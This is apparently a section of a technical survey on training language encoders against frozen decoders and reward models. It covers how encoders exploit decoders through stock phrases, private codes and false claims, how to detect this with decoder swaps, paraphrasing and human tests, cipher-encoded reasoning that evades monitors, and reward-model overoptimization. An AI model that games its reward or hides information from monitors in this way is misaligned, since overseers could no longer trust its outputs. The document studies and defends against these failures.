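Image captioning was an early large-scale example of exploitation. Captioning models traditionally learned to imitate human captions, which tend to mention only the obvious objects. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner to maximize the similarity that a frozen CLIP model assigns to the caption and the image. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for texts, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to give matching images and texts similar vectors.

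Reward training made the captions more informative but much worse as English. Given the caption, a CLIP model ranked the right image first in 42.5% of cases, up from 21.8% before this training and above the 29.5% for human captions. But CIDEr, which measures overlap with the wording of human captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. The captions repeated words and ended in stray words. The caption for a picture of a man cycling past a train ended in "motion stance ear stance", and captions for pictures of elephants, zebras and boats had similar endings.

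The form of this reward probably contributed. A decoder that chooses among candidate images computes the log-probability

log [exp m(c, i) / Σ exp m(c, i′)],

where m(c, i) is the match between caption c and target i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If a stock ending raises the match with every image by the same amount, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor and the reward does not change. Cho and colleagues rewarded the similarity to the target alone, so such an ending would earn its full value every time. They did not test whether "motion stance" raises the similarity to all images, but its appearance on unrelated pictures suggests that it does. The bound on transmitted information does not apply to this reward either, because raw similarity is not a probability over images.

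Cho and colleagues repaired much of the damage by also training CLIP to detect bad grammar. They corrupted copies of human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained CLIP's text network with a small added classifier to distinguish the originals from the corrupted copies. They then froze the network and classifier and added the classifier's probability of good grammar to the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, the repetition largely stopped, and the right image still came first 35.8% of the time. The new captions were not always sensible; one described a single zebra as "standing together" in the snow.

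People compared these captions with ones the captioner wrote before reward training. They preferred the new captions in 49.0% of cases and the old ones in 41.8%, a lead small enough to be chance with 500 judgements. The lead was clearer against a captioner trained to maximize CIDEr, 51.0% to 30.8%. People judged only which caption described the image better, not whether they could pick out the image from the caption.

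*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the failure and found that it begins within a few training steps. In the main comparison, training against CLIP raised the average number of repeated words per caption from 1.5 to 11.2 and lowered CIDEr from 112.4 to 1.1. A version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions, which agrees better with human ratings of ordinary captions, was harder to exploit. Captions trained against it still averaged 5.1 repeated words, and their CIDEr was 40.7.

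Moratelli and colleagues then collected the bad captions from the two captioners that had exploited CLIP, and trained CLIP to match those captions less closely to their images. They froze the corrected CLIP and trained a new captioner against it, which gave 2.6 repeated words and a CIDEr of 81.4. When they instead corrected CLIP with captions they had artificially damaged to imitate the usual failures, CIDEr reached only 41.2. This suggests that training an encoder exposes weaknesses that its designers would not think to list. All of these measures are automatic, so it is uncertain whether human readers would find the captions better.

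### Fixed decoders that produced little drift

Training a captioner against a frozen CLIP does not always produce gibberish. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) also froze CLIP, but had it pick the target from 100 images and used the log-probability it gave the target as the reward. They trained the captioner with a very low learning rate and no KL penalty. CLIP's accuracy at picking the target rose from 82.5% to 94.4% on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images.

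A fall in similarity to reference captions can mean either that the encoder is exploiting the decoder or that it has moved away from poor references, and a test with readers can tell the two apart. In Dessì and colleagues' experiment, CIDEr on Conceptual Captions fell from 87.2 to 55.3. The reference captions there are texts that web pages attached to their images, and many describe very little. One reads "digital art selected for the #", where the trained encoder wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". On COCO, which has proper descriptions and which the encoder had not trained on, CIDEr rose from 37.0 to 53.2. On Conceptual Captions, people also identified the target more successfully from the trained encoder's captions than from the original captioner's or the web texts. The web texts are a low standard, but the improvement over the original captioner shows that training with the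 reward taught the encoder something people could use.

Singh and colleagues trained an encoder on a task based on the party game Dixit. The encoder earned a reward when one frozen decoder picked the target from four images and a second one did not. The two decoders were copies of the same network, but the second received the images cropped, blurred or without colour. When the second decoder received images without colour, the encoder's best strategy was to describe only colours, and after training it did so in every caption of the simplest test images. For a yellow jacket with a black hood, it eventually wrote just "yellow".

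They attribute the low drift mainly to how little of the encoder could change. Its image network and its 1.4-billion-parameter language model stayed frozen, and training on the reward updated only an adapter between them, which held less than 0.1% of the parameters. Training more than the adapter produced more drift. A length penalty also discouraged rambling.

The form of the reward also mattered. In one variant, Singh and colleagues removed the distractors and rewarded the difference between the two decoders' match scores for the target. In the test without colour, the encoder tended to name the same colour for every image, which increased the reward but made the captions useless for identifying anything.

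The evidence for low drift has gaps. Singh and colleagues used no human readers, and they measured accuracy with the same decoders they trained against. Even the successful runs show traces of exploitation. In the colour task, the second decoder did worse than chance, which a lack of colour information cannot explain. The encoder seems to have found a way to mislead this decoder while informing the other. The captions sometimes included the word "background", and the researchers suspect that it steered the decoder towards images with more dark background.

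In the text-only game of Stöpler and colleagues, the outcome depended on which model the encoder started from. An encoder with little language training (about 70 million tokens) soon produced nonsense in all four runs. The reward never rose, so this was a failure to learn rather than exploitation of the frozen decoder. A standard pretrained model of 60 million parameters did learn, and its summaries stayed recognisable as text.

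The encoder's changes in style are easy to trace to the reward. Without a penalty on length, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%, since copying more text is safer when the question is unknown. With a strong penalty, the encoder dropped function words and wrote in a telegraphic style. Stöpler and colleagues had already found that removing such words from a passage hardly affects the decoder's answers, so the encoder could shorten its summaries this way without making the answers much worse. When they penalized text to which the decoder assigned low probability, instead of long text, the telegraphic style mostly disappeared. People can usually read telegraphic text, so this drift may be harmless, but the experiment didn't test the summaries on people or held-out decoders. It also ran for only 240 training steps, which left little time for stranger messages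 to appear.

### A simulator of human decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained its decoder on what people did after reading a message, whereas all the decoders described so far learned from captions, questions or web text. The task was to judge whether a short social media post came from a person or an AI. The encoder, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, read the post and wrote two to six hints about what to look for, without giving a verdict.

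Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read posts with hints written by other leading models. These hints were of little use, and people were right 51.3% of the time. The decoder was meant to predict these decisions, including the mistaken ones. It averages the outputs of five small networks that take as input Qwen's internal representation of the post and the hints. On posts it had not seen, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, close to the 72.9% maximum for any predictor that doesn't know who is deciding. Given the post alone, it predicted 60.8%, so its predictions did depend on the hints.

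They then froze the decoder and rewarded the encoder with the log-probability of a correct human decision. Several safeguards limited exploitation. Training used a KL penalty and a small penalty per token, and a floor on the reward limited the effect of extreme predictions. Every hint had to follow a template beginning "Look for", and training made only three passes over about 1,130 posts.

The gain carried over to people. In a randomized experiment with 693 participants and new posts, those who read the trained encoder's hints were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% to 55.1% for three other training methods, after adjustment for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the participants. Shu and colleagues don't report how well the simulator predicted people would do with the trained hints, so the result shows a real improvement but not how much of the rise in decoder score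 was genuine.

One of the three alternatives used the same procedure but trained its simulator on 21,263 decisions that Qwen made while playing a human participant. This simulator fitted its own data much more closely than the simulator trained on human decisions (log loss of 0.13, compared with 0.50), partly because Qwen's decisions were more consistent. Yet people given its hints reached only 55.1% accuracy. Qwen was right in 76.4% of its decisions, so it could often recognise AI text where people could not, and a simulator of Qwen had little chance to learn which hints people need. High accuracy on held-out data therefore does not guarantee that a decoder models the intended readers.

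Participants may have followed cues in the hints without learning to judge the text themselves. The encoder can often tell whether a person or an AI wrote a post, and its wording can reveal this even though the template forbids a verdict. The trained encoder pointed to features such as "carefully balanced disclaimers" in AI posts and awkward grammar in human posts. In the original data, people identified AI posts 65.3% of the time when the hints mentioned features typical of AI, and 37.3% of the time when the hints mentioned features typical of people. Following such cues counts as success in this experiment, since people understood the message. A developer who wants to teach people to recognise AI text would have to test them afterwards without hints.

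### Conditions that made exploitation more or less likely

The evidence is most direct for the size of the message space, because Wang and colleagues varied it and held the rest of the method constant. The other results fit the same pattern. The rerankers of Lazaridou and colleagues chose from 20 ordinary captions and did well with people, and the successful hints had to follow a template. The relevant message space is the set of messages the encoder is likely to sample, which can be much smaller than the set it could write. For example, a large pretrained model has a huge vocabulary but rarely produces strings of unrelated tokens.

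A strong starting language model therefore helps in the same way as a small vocabulary, as long as training preserves it. The encoders that began with little or no English ended up producing private codes or nonsense. The captioner that Lazaridou and colleagues fine-tuned without a KL penalty started with fluent English but lost it. Singh and colleagues preserved their language model by freezing it, and Shu and colleagues did so by training a small set of added weights under a KL penalty.

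The effect of longer training is harder to judge from these experiments, because the number of updates alone is a poor guide to how much the encoder changed. Dessì and colleagues made up to 56,000 updates and Wang and colleagues made roughly 47,000, but Dessì and colleagues used a learning rate 10,000 times lower. Both used the Adam optimizer, which moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one update. A weight could therefore move by a total of at most about 0.006 in the experiment of Dessì and colleagues and about 47 in that of Wang and colleagues. The networks are too different for an exact comparison, but the good captions of Dessì and colleagues came from an encoder whose weights had barely changed.

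Distance does not explain everything, however. Moratelli and colleagues used a learning rate only ten times higher than Dessì and colleagues did, and their captioners broke down within a few steps. Their reward had no distractors, so stock phrases could raise it immediately. None of these experiments trained one encoder for a long time against a frozen decoder and tested its messages on people at regular intervals, so they cannot show when the gains for human readers stop.

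## How to test whether the encoder is exploiting its decoder

Exploitation raises the decoder score without helping other readers, so the score alone cannot reveal it. Tests for it range from scoring a batch of messages with a language model, which takes minutes, to experiments with people. Nearly all of them require comparing messages with ones from before reward training. A developer should therefore save a fixed set of states before that training starts, along with the reference policy's messages about them and, if possible, human-written ones.

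### Fluency and confidence

The easiest test is to compute the log-probability of the messages under an independent language model. The reference policy is a poor choice if training uses a KL penalty, because the penalty already rewards the encoder for messages that are probable under that model. A steep fall in log-probability is a sign of repetition or garbled text. But the test misses fluent messages with a hidden meaning, such as "Mike has a hat", and can flag harmless telegraphic summaries.

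Log-probability also poorly predicts which messages people understand. Lazaridou and colleagues tested nine sets of messages from their encoders. The language model's log-probability significantly predicted human success in three sets, and word overlap with human captions did so in six.

A developer can measure the decoder's confidence on deliberately odd messages almost as easily, even before training the encoder. These messages can be random tokens, shuffled captions or captions of unrelated images. With three candidate images, the decoder should spread its probability evenly, which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats. If it puts 99% on one image and splits the rest, the entropy is only 0.06 nats. Wang and colleagues used this measure to diagnose their overconfident decoder.

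High confidence on odd messages shows that the decoder is vulnerable, not that the encoder has exploited it. The average confidence can understate the vulnerability, because the encoder needs only one odd message per state. It therefore helps to sample many thousands of odd messages and record the highest probability the decoder assigns to each image. After training, the encoder's own messages are unsuitable for this test, because the encoder has learned to send them for the states the decoder already favours.

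### The held-out decoder swap

For a swap, the developer trains a held-out decoder on the same task, with separate data and a different random start, and has both decoders read the same messages about the same states. With q_T for the training decoder and q_H for the held-out one, the gap between their scores is

gap = E[log q_T(S|M)] − E[log q_H(S|M)].

Each score is the information in the messages minus the decoder's misreading, up to the same constant. The information cancels, which leaves

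gap = E[KL(p(S|M) ‖ q_H(S|M))] − E[KL(p(S|M) ‖ q_T(S|M))].

The gap therefore measures how much worse the held-out decoder reads these messages, but it does not identify the cause. An undertrained held-out decoder, for example, will misread everything, including plain English.

Suppose that in the two-state example the training decoder gives the true state a probability of 0.90 after plain words, and a weak held-out decoder gives it 0.70. The gap is ln(0.90/0.70) = 0.25 nats, even though the encoder has not exploited its decoder. After the encoder switches to nonsense tokens, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.50, and the gap is 0.68 nats. Subtracting the 0.25 nats measured on the saved messages leaves 0.43 nats that arose during training. Wang and colleagues could rule out general weakness more simply, because their held-out decoders performed well on correct captions but only at chance on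 the encoder's messages.

Subtraction is only a partial remedy, because the gap can also grow without any exploitation. The encoder may learn to write more detailed messages, and a weak decoder may be unable to use the added detail.

Decoders can also differ in how well they do without a message, for instance by answering some questions about a picture from general knowledge. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gap that allows for this by comparing how much each decoder's success improves when it receives the message. In a reference game this changes nothing, because both decoders are equally likely to guess correctly without the message. In other tasks it can reverse the effect of a weak decoder. In one case the gap was negative because a three-billion-parameter model, which could do less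 on its own, gained more from a larger model's readable reasoning than the larger model itself did. The comparison is therefore cleanest when the decoders have similar ability.

Anwar and colleagues prefer task accuracy to log-probabilities, which vary with a model's style. Accuracy also limits the influence of single errors. A held-out decoder that assigns the true state a probability of 1% incurs a log loss of 4.6 nats on that message, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average log loss, though it is easy to report both measures.

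The held-out decoder must never train on the encoder's messages. A decoder that does, like the fresh decoders of Rita and colleagues, will learn a private code as readily as English. Its score is a useful measure of how much information the messages contain, but it doesn't show whether the encoder is exploiting its original decoder.

### Whether true claims survive

A better way to control for a weak held-out decoder is to check how it uses individual claims. General weakness makes the decoder use both true and false claims less, whereas losing a private code makes it use only the false ones less.

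Dingeto tested this in the synthetic setting described earlier, where the ground truth is known. Small language models learned template stories with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The encoder described an activation taken between the third and fourth slots, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending. A second scenario, set in a marketplace, used different vocabularies and two templates.

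Dingeto separates the truth of a claim from the decoder's reliance on it. To measure reliance, Dingeto changes one claim to a false or different alternative, runs the decoder again and records the drop:

reliance on claim c = r(message) − r(message with c changed),

where r is the reconstruction score, 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The decoder counts as relying on a claim if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

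In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass and then juggles. The encoder wrote that Mia is at a market with a mirror and then paints, and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14. Changing "Mia", the only true claim of the five, lowered it by 0.01. The reconstruction depended on three false claims, including the painting, an event that the activation could not have encoded.

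All five standard runs, three with stories and two with marketplaces, produced wording that exploited the decoder. In the affected slots, the share of claims the decoder relied on exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. Switching to an independent decoder cut reliance in those slots from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 but left reliance on true claims intact. The two decoders' overall scores differed by 0.17 to 0.38.

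Two further checks support the interpretation that these were private codes. A second independent decoder, trained on descriptions with different wording and fact order, gave results within about 0.05 of the first, so unfamiliar phrasing does not explain the loss. When Dingeto trained the underlying models to keep chosen facts easy to read from their activations, no codes appeared and the score gap from swapping decoders shrank to about 0.003, which shows that the swap test gives a result near zero when there are no codes to find.

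In all of these runs, the decoder trained together with its encoder, so the study validates the test but does not show a frozen decoder being exploited. A developer with a frozen decoder can follow the same procedure, and would interpret as exploitation any false wording that only the training decoder relies on. The evidence for the procedure is also narrow, because the models are small, the claims come from short fixed lists, and most of Dingeto's results outside the synthetic setting rest on a single seed.

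### Rewording the message

Paraphrasing tests whether the score depends on exact wording. Another model rewords each message without changing its meaning, and the original decoder reads the new version. A large drop in the score suggests that the encoder was using word choice, order or punctuation to convey information that isn't in the message's plain meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small drops when they paraphrased their encoder's explanations, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French, and the drops did not grow over training. Summarizing the explanations or rewriting them to remove contradictions caused much larger drops, but these changes also remove information, so the drops are hard to interpret. Dingeto's figures for the publicly released encoder show the same pattern in more detail.

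| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

These results count against a code in the surface of the text, but they are little evidence about a code in its claims, because a faithful paraphrase preserves them. A paraphrase of the story about Mia would still put her at a market, and "Mike is wearing a hat" could work as well as "Mike has a hat". The test also produces false alarms. A frozen decoder trained on a narrow set of captions may do badly on any paraphrase, so the drop needs to be compared with the drop for paraphrased human captions.

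A version of this test that takes more compute trains a model on the reworded text. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its written reasoning did not degrade its performance, which is some evidence against hidden content. Anwar and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison can mislead in both directions. It can miss a real code if the hidden content survives the paraphrase or if the model in training never learns to use it. A paraphraser that drops legitimate reasoning steps can also cause a difference in performance when there is no code.

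### Changing one claim at a time

Editing claims one at a time takes more compute than paraphrasing, because each claim needs its own edit and decoder run. The editor must also change only the target claim. One editing model that Dingeto tried did this 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote surrounding text, which inflated apparent reliance about sevenfold. Another model made valid edits 99.3% of the time. Covering the claim with neutral filler needs no editing model, and its results on which claims mattered almost perfectly matched those from valid edits.

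The threshold for counting a claim as one the decoder relied on has to be above the noise. For the released encoder, 95% of edits that should have made no difference moved the score by less than 0.017. The share of claims the decoder relied on was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10, so at either threshold most specific claims hardly mattered when changed one at a time. If two phrases convey the same fact, changing only one may not change the score even if the decoder relies on that fact, so it makes sense to also test changing related claims together.

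A drop in score after a claim is deleted does not show that the claim is true, as Mia's story illustrates. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But the trend was noisy within single explanations, and they call the decoder only a weak verifier of individual claims. They also found repetition to be a rough guide, since claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

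Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the encoder and decoder. Such evidence is easy to get when the claim describes a picture or a passage of text, but may be impossible to get when it describes what a model believes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the explanations mentioned testing less often or equally often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation encoding the prompt's artificial style would respond in the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

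### Searching for the cheapest falsehood

Testing with random edits overstates how well a decoder penalizes falsehoods, because the errors of an encoder in training are not random. One of Dingeto's experiments shows how much the choice of errors matters when the decoder scoring them is fixed. That decoder had trained with its encoder earlier but was frozen during this experiment.

Dingeto took true words from explanations of activations in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and replaced each with a word that was absent from the text, chosen from a list of 64 common content words. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173 on average. The false word with the highest recomputed score lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less. This search used a short list and no reinforcement learning, whereas an encoder with a full vocabulary and thousands of updates has many more falsehoods to choose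 from.

A direct check on the activation held up better, but only when the model had been trained to keep the relevant words readable. In a model that Dingeto trained this way, a separate linear probe, which the edits could not affect, ranked true words above the chosen false ones 95% of the time. In an ordinary copy of the model, the probe did no better than chance, so an independent check helps only if it can read the fact in question from the activation.

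Using one of these tests as a reward also makes it less reliable. Dingeto tried training the released encoder to make claims that its decoder relied on. The reward rose, but a separate claim-by-claim audit found no improvement, apparently because the encoder had learned to merge and repackage sentences in ways that raised its score. Using a held-out decoder to choose the best of many checkpoints causes a milder form of the same problem, so at least one held-out decoder should be used only for the final test.

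### Misreadings that the decoders share

Every automatic test can miss a misreading that all the decoders share. Suppose nearly all red shapes in the training captions are circles. Decoders trained on those captions from different random starts may all take "the red one" to mean the circle, even when a red square is beside it. An encoder can use the phrase that way, and swapping decoders will show no gap. Paraphrases and edited claims won't expose the misreading either, since the same decoders read them.

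Training the held-out decoder on different data, or using a different kind of model, makes a shared error less likely. When Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write reasoning in a cipher, readers based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than readers based on the newer GPT-5. Perhaps models of the same family could partly read the cipher, though the researchers also suggest that stricter safeguards may have held GPT-5 back. The later discussion of decoder ensembles covers how often models share misreadings.

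The choice of question given to the decoders can also hide a problem. In another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, an encoding scrambled words but left numbers intact. The gap was near zero when the decoders had to solve the mathematics problem, but large when they had to find remarks about being evaluated. If people will rely on a message for several purposes, each purpose needs its own swap.

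### Human readers

Only human readers can show whether people understand a message, so scores for overlap with reference texts cannot replace them. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) notes that such scores miss cases where people interpret a message differently from the decoder, and therefore tested its encoders in 1,000 games with human readers. It also measured how well people did with messages from other people, which gives a realistic upper benchmark for the encoders.

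The sample has to be large enough to detect the effect. With 400 judgements per encoder, as in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, a four-point fall would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000, the standard error of the difference drops from about three points to two. Human success should also be compared with its starting level, because people may do worse than the decoder even on ordinary messages.

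Readers who see many messages from one encoder can learn its habits, which would make a private code look like good English. Lazaridou and colleagues guarded against this by mixing messages from several similar encoders in each session. Withholding the correct answers until the end should also make those habits harder to learn. People can often pick the right image from the general subject alone, so it is also useful to ask them what specific claims they took from the message and check those claims against the state.

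### From readings to a diagnosis

These tests can mislead if the decoder is stale, meaning that the states have changed since it was trained. Staleness may lower the decoder's score while exploitation raises it, so the score may look flat. Testing the decoder on ordinary messages paired with current states helps separate the two effects. The encoder wrote none of those messages, so a poor result points to staleness. The held-out decoder needs the same check, because a stale one produces a gap between the two decoders' scores even without exploitation.

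| Readings | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The training decoder, held-out decoders and people all do better than before | The encoder has improved |
| Only the training decoder does better, and held-out decoders still read ordinary messages well | Exploitation if the decoder was frozen; co-adaptation if it was learning |
| The held-out decoder does worse by the same margin on saved messages, and makes less use of true claims too | A weak held-out decoder |
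| Training and held-out decoders do better, but people do not | A shared misreading, or information that people cannot use |
| Log-probability under an independent language model collapses while the decoder score rises | Off-distribution messages; a swap will show whether other decoders can read them |
| Paraphrasing costs far more for the encoder's messages than for human ones | Dependence on exact wording |
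| Changing a false claim affects the training decoder but not the held-out one | That claim is a private signal |
| Changing claims affects neither decoder | The score is no evidence for those claims |
| Held-out decoders fail, but a new decoder trained on the encoder's messages succeeds | The information is present in a form that ordinary readers do not know |
| The frozen decoder does worse on ordinary messages about current states, and realigning the states restores it | Staleness |
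| Every reader does worse on the encoder's messages, but ordinary messages about current states read as well as before | The encoder has lost information or failed to learn |

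## How far to optimize: what reward-model overoptimization teaches

The tests described so far can show that an encoder is exploiting its decoder at a given point in training. A developer also needs to know when to stop training, because early gains in decoder score often help people and later ones may not. The best measurements of such a turning point come from a related problem, training a language model against a frozen model of human preferences.

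### How true quality rises and then falls

People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. Under the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so if A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains a second model, the policy, to write answers that score highly.

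*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested how far a summarizer can be optimized against a reward model. The researchers trained summarizers under KL penalties of different strengths, which left them at different distances from the starting policy, and asked people to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, an effect called overoptimization. Eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

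Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

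The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and the main runs used no KL penalty. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer by proxy score described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

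### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d = √KL, where KL is the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why the square root is natural. A small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, so the reward should at first rise linearly with d.

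For the gain in gold score over the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly that improvement falls off. The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times that distance.

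The table gives a worked example of each. The coefficients are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 7.39 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 54.6 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 16 nats | 403 nats |
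| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |

The last two rows hold for any positive α and β. Both curves are flat near the peak, and optimizing twice as far as the peak gives a worse result than stopping halfway to it. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

The KL of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't need to be measured. Four nats corresponds to choosing among about 148 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed that it predicted the results at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The other curve is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

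KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. A small, targeted change can also do a lot of damage while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

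The fitted coefficients are now mainly of historical interest because they describe reward models from the GPT-3 generation, but some of the patterns are still useful. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A policy with six billion parameters reached its peak quality at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow these curves.

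*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the shape of the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality, this curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

### Why the curve turns down

Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If optimization raises the proxy score by one point, it raises the true score on average by

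Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length even in answers far longer than people want. They associate noise with a lower α and these off-distribution failures with β. The off-distribution messages in the reference games are the same kind of failure.

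### How large a KL budget the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It contains a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy has M comparisons to learn from, and its average KL from a starting policy that has no information about the rewards may not exceed K. However it uses the data, its gain in true reward is at most

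σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first of the proof's two bounds on the gain comes from the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed, so very high values are exponentially rare. A standard inequality then implies that a shift of K nats from that policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

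The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing an answer outside the data yields only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the best suitable answer in the data, and the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

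If p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, then 2pM is 6,000 and ln 6,001 is about 8.7 nats. The gain therefore cannot exceed 4.2σ, even with a KL budget above 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 11.0 nats but the limit by only 12%, to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the budget with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

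The 8.7 nats should not be taken as a target. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which ln(p√(2M)) replaces ln(1 + 2pM), which gives only 2.0 nats with the same numbers. The value of p also cannot be read off a dataset, because it is a stylized measure of how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The model also assumes that an answer's reward carries no information about similar answers, although the purpose of a reward model is to generalize to them. The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget already found by experiment than for setting one from scratch.

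The experiments support the logarithmic form. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data show sharply diminishing returns but hardly settle the exact form. The pattern held when a third of the labels were flipped at random, with close pairs most likely to be flipped. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

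### From reward models to decoders

The two problems have the same parts.

| Training against a reward model | Training against a frozen decoder |
|---|---|
| Policy that writes answers | Encoder that writes messages |
| Starting policy | Reference policy |
| Frozen proxy reward model | Frozen decoder |
| Comparisons that trained the reward model | Messages and states that trained the decoder |
| People's preferences, or a gold model's | Human readers' success, or a held-out decoder's |

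High accuracy on ordinary test data is weak evidence that a model will work well as a reward, and this should hold for a frozen decoder too. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a reward model to recognise valid Sudoku grids. Its million training examples included 500 invalid grids labelled as valid, all ending in 7, and no other grid ended in 7. The reward model was right on 99.3% of its test set, yet it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. A generator trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. When a generator only imitated the grids labelled valid, 74.7% of its grids were valid. A few hundred captions attached to the wrong pictures in a decoder's training data could do similar damage.

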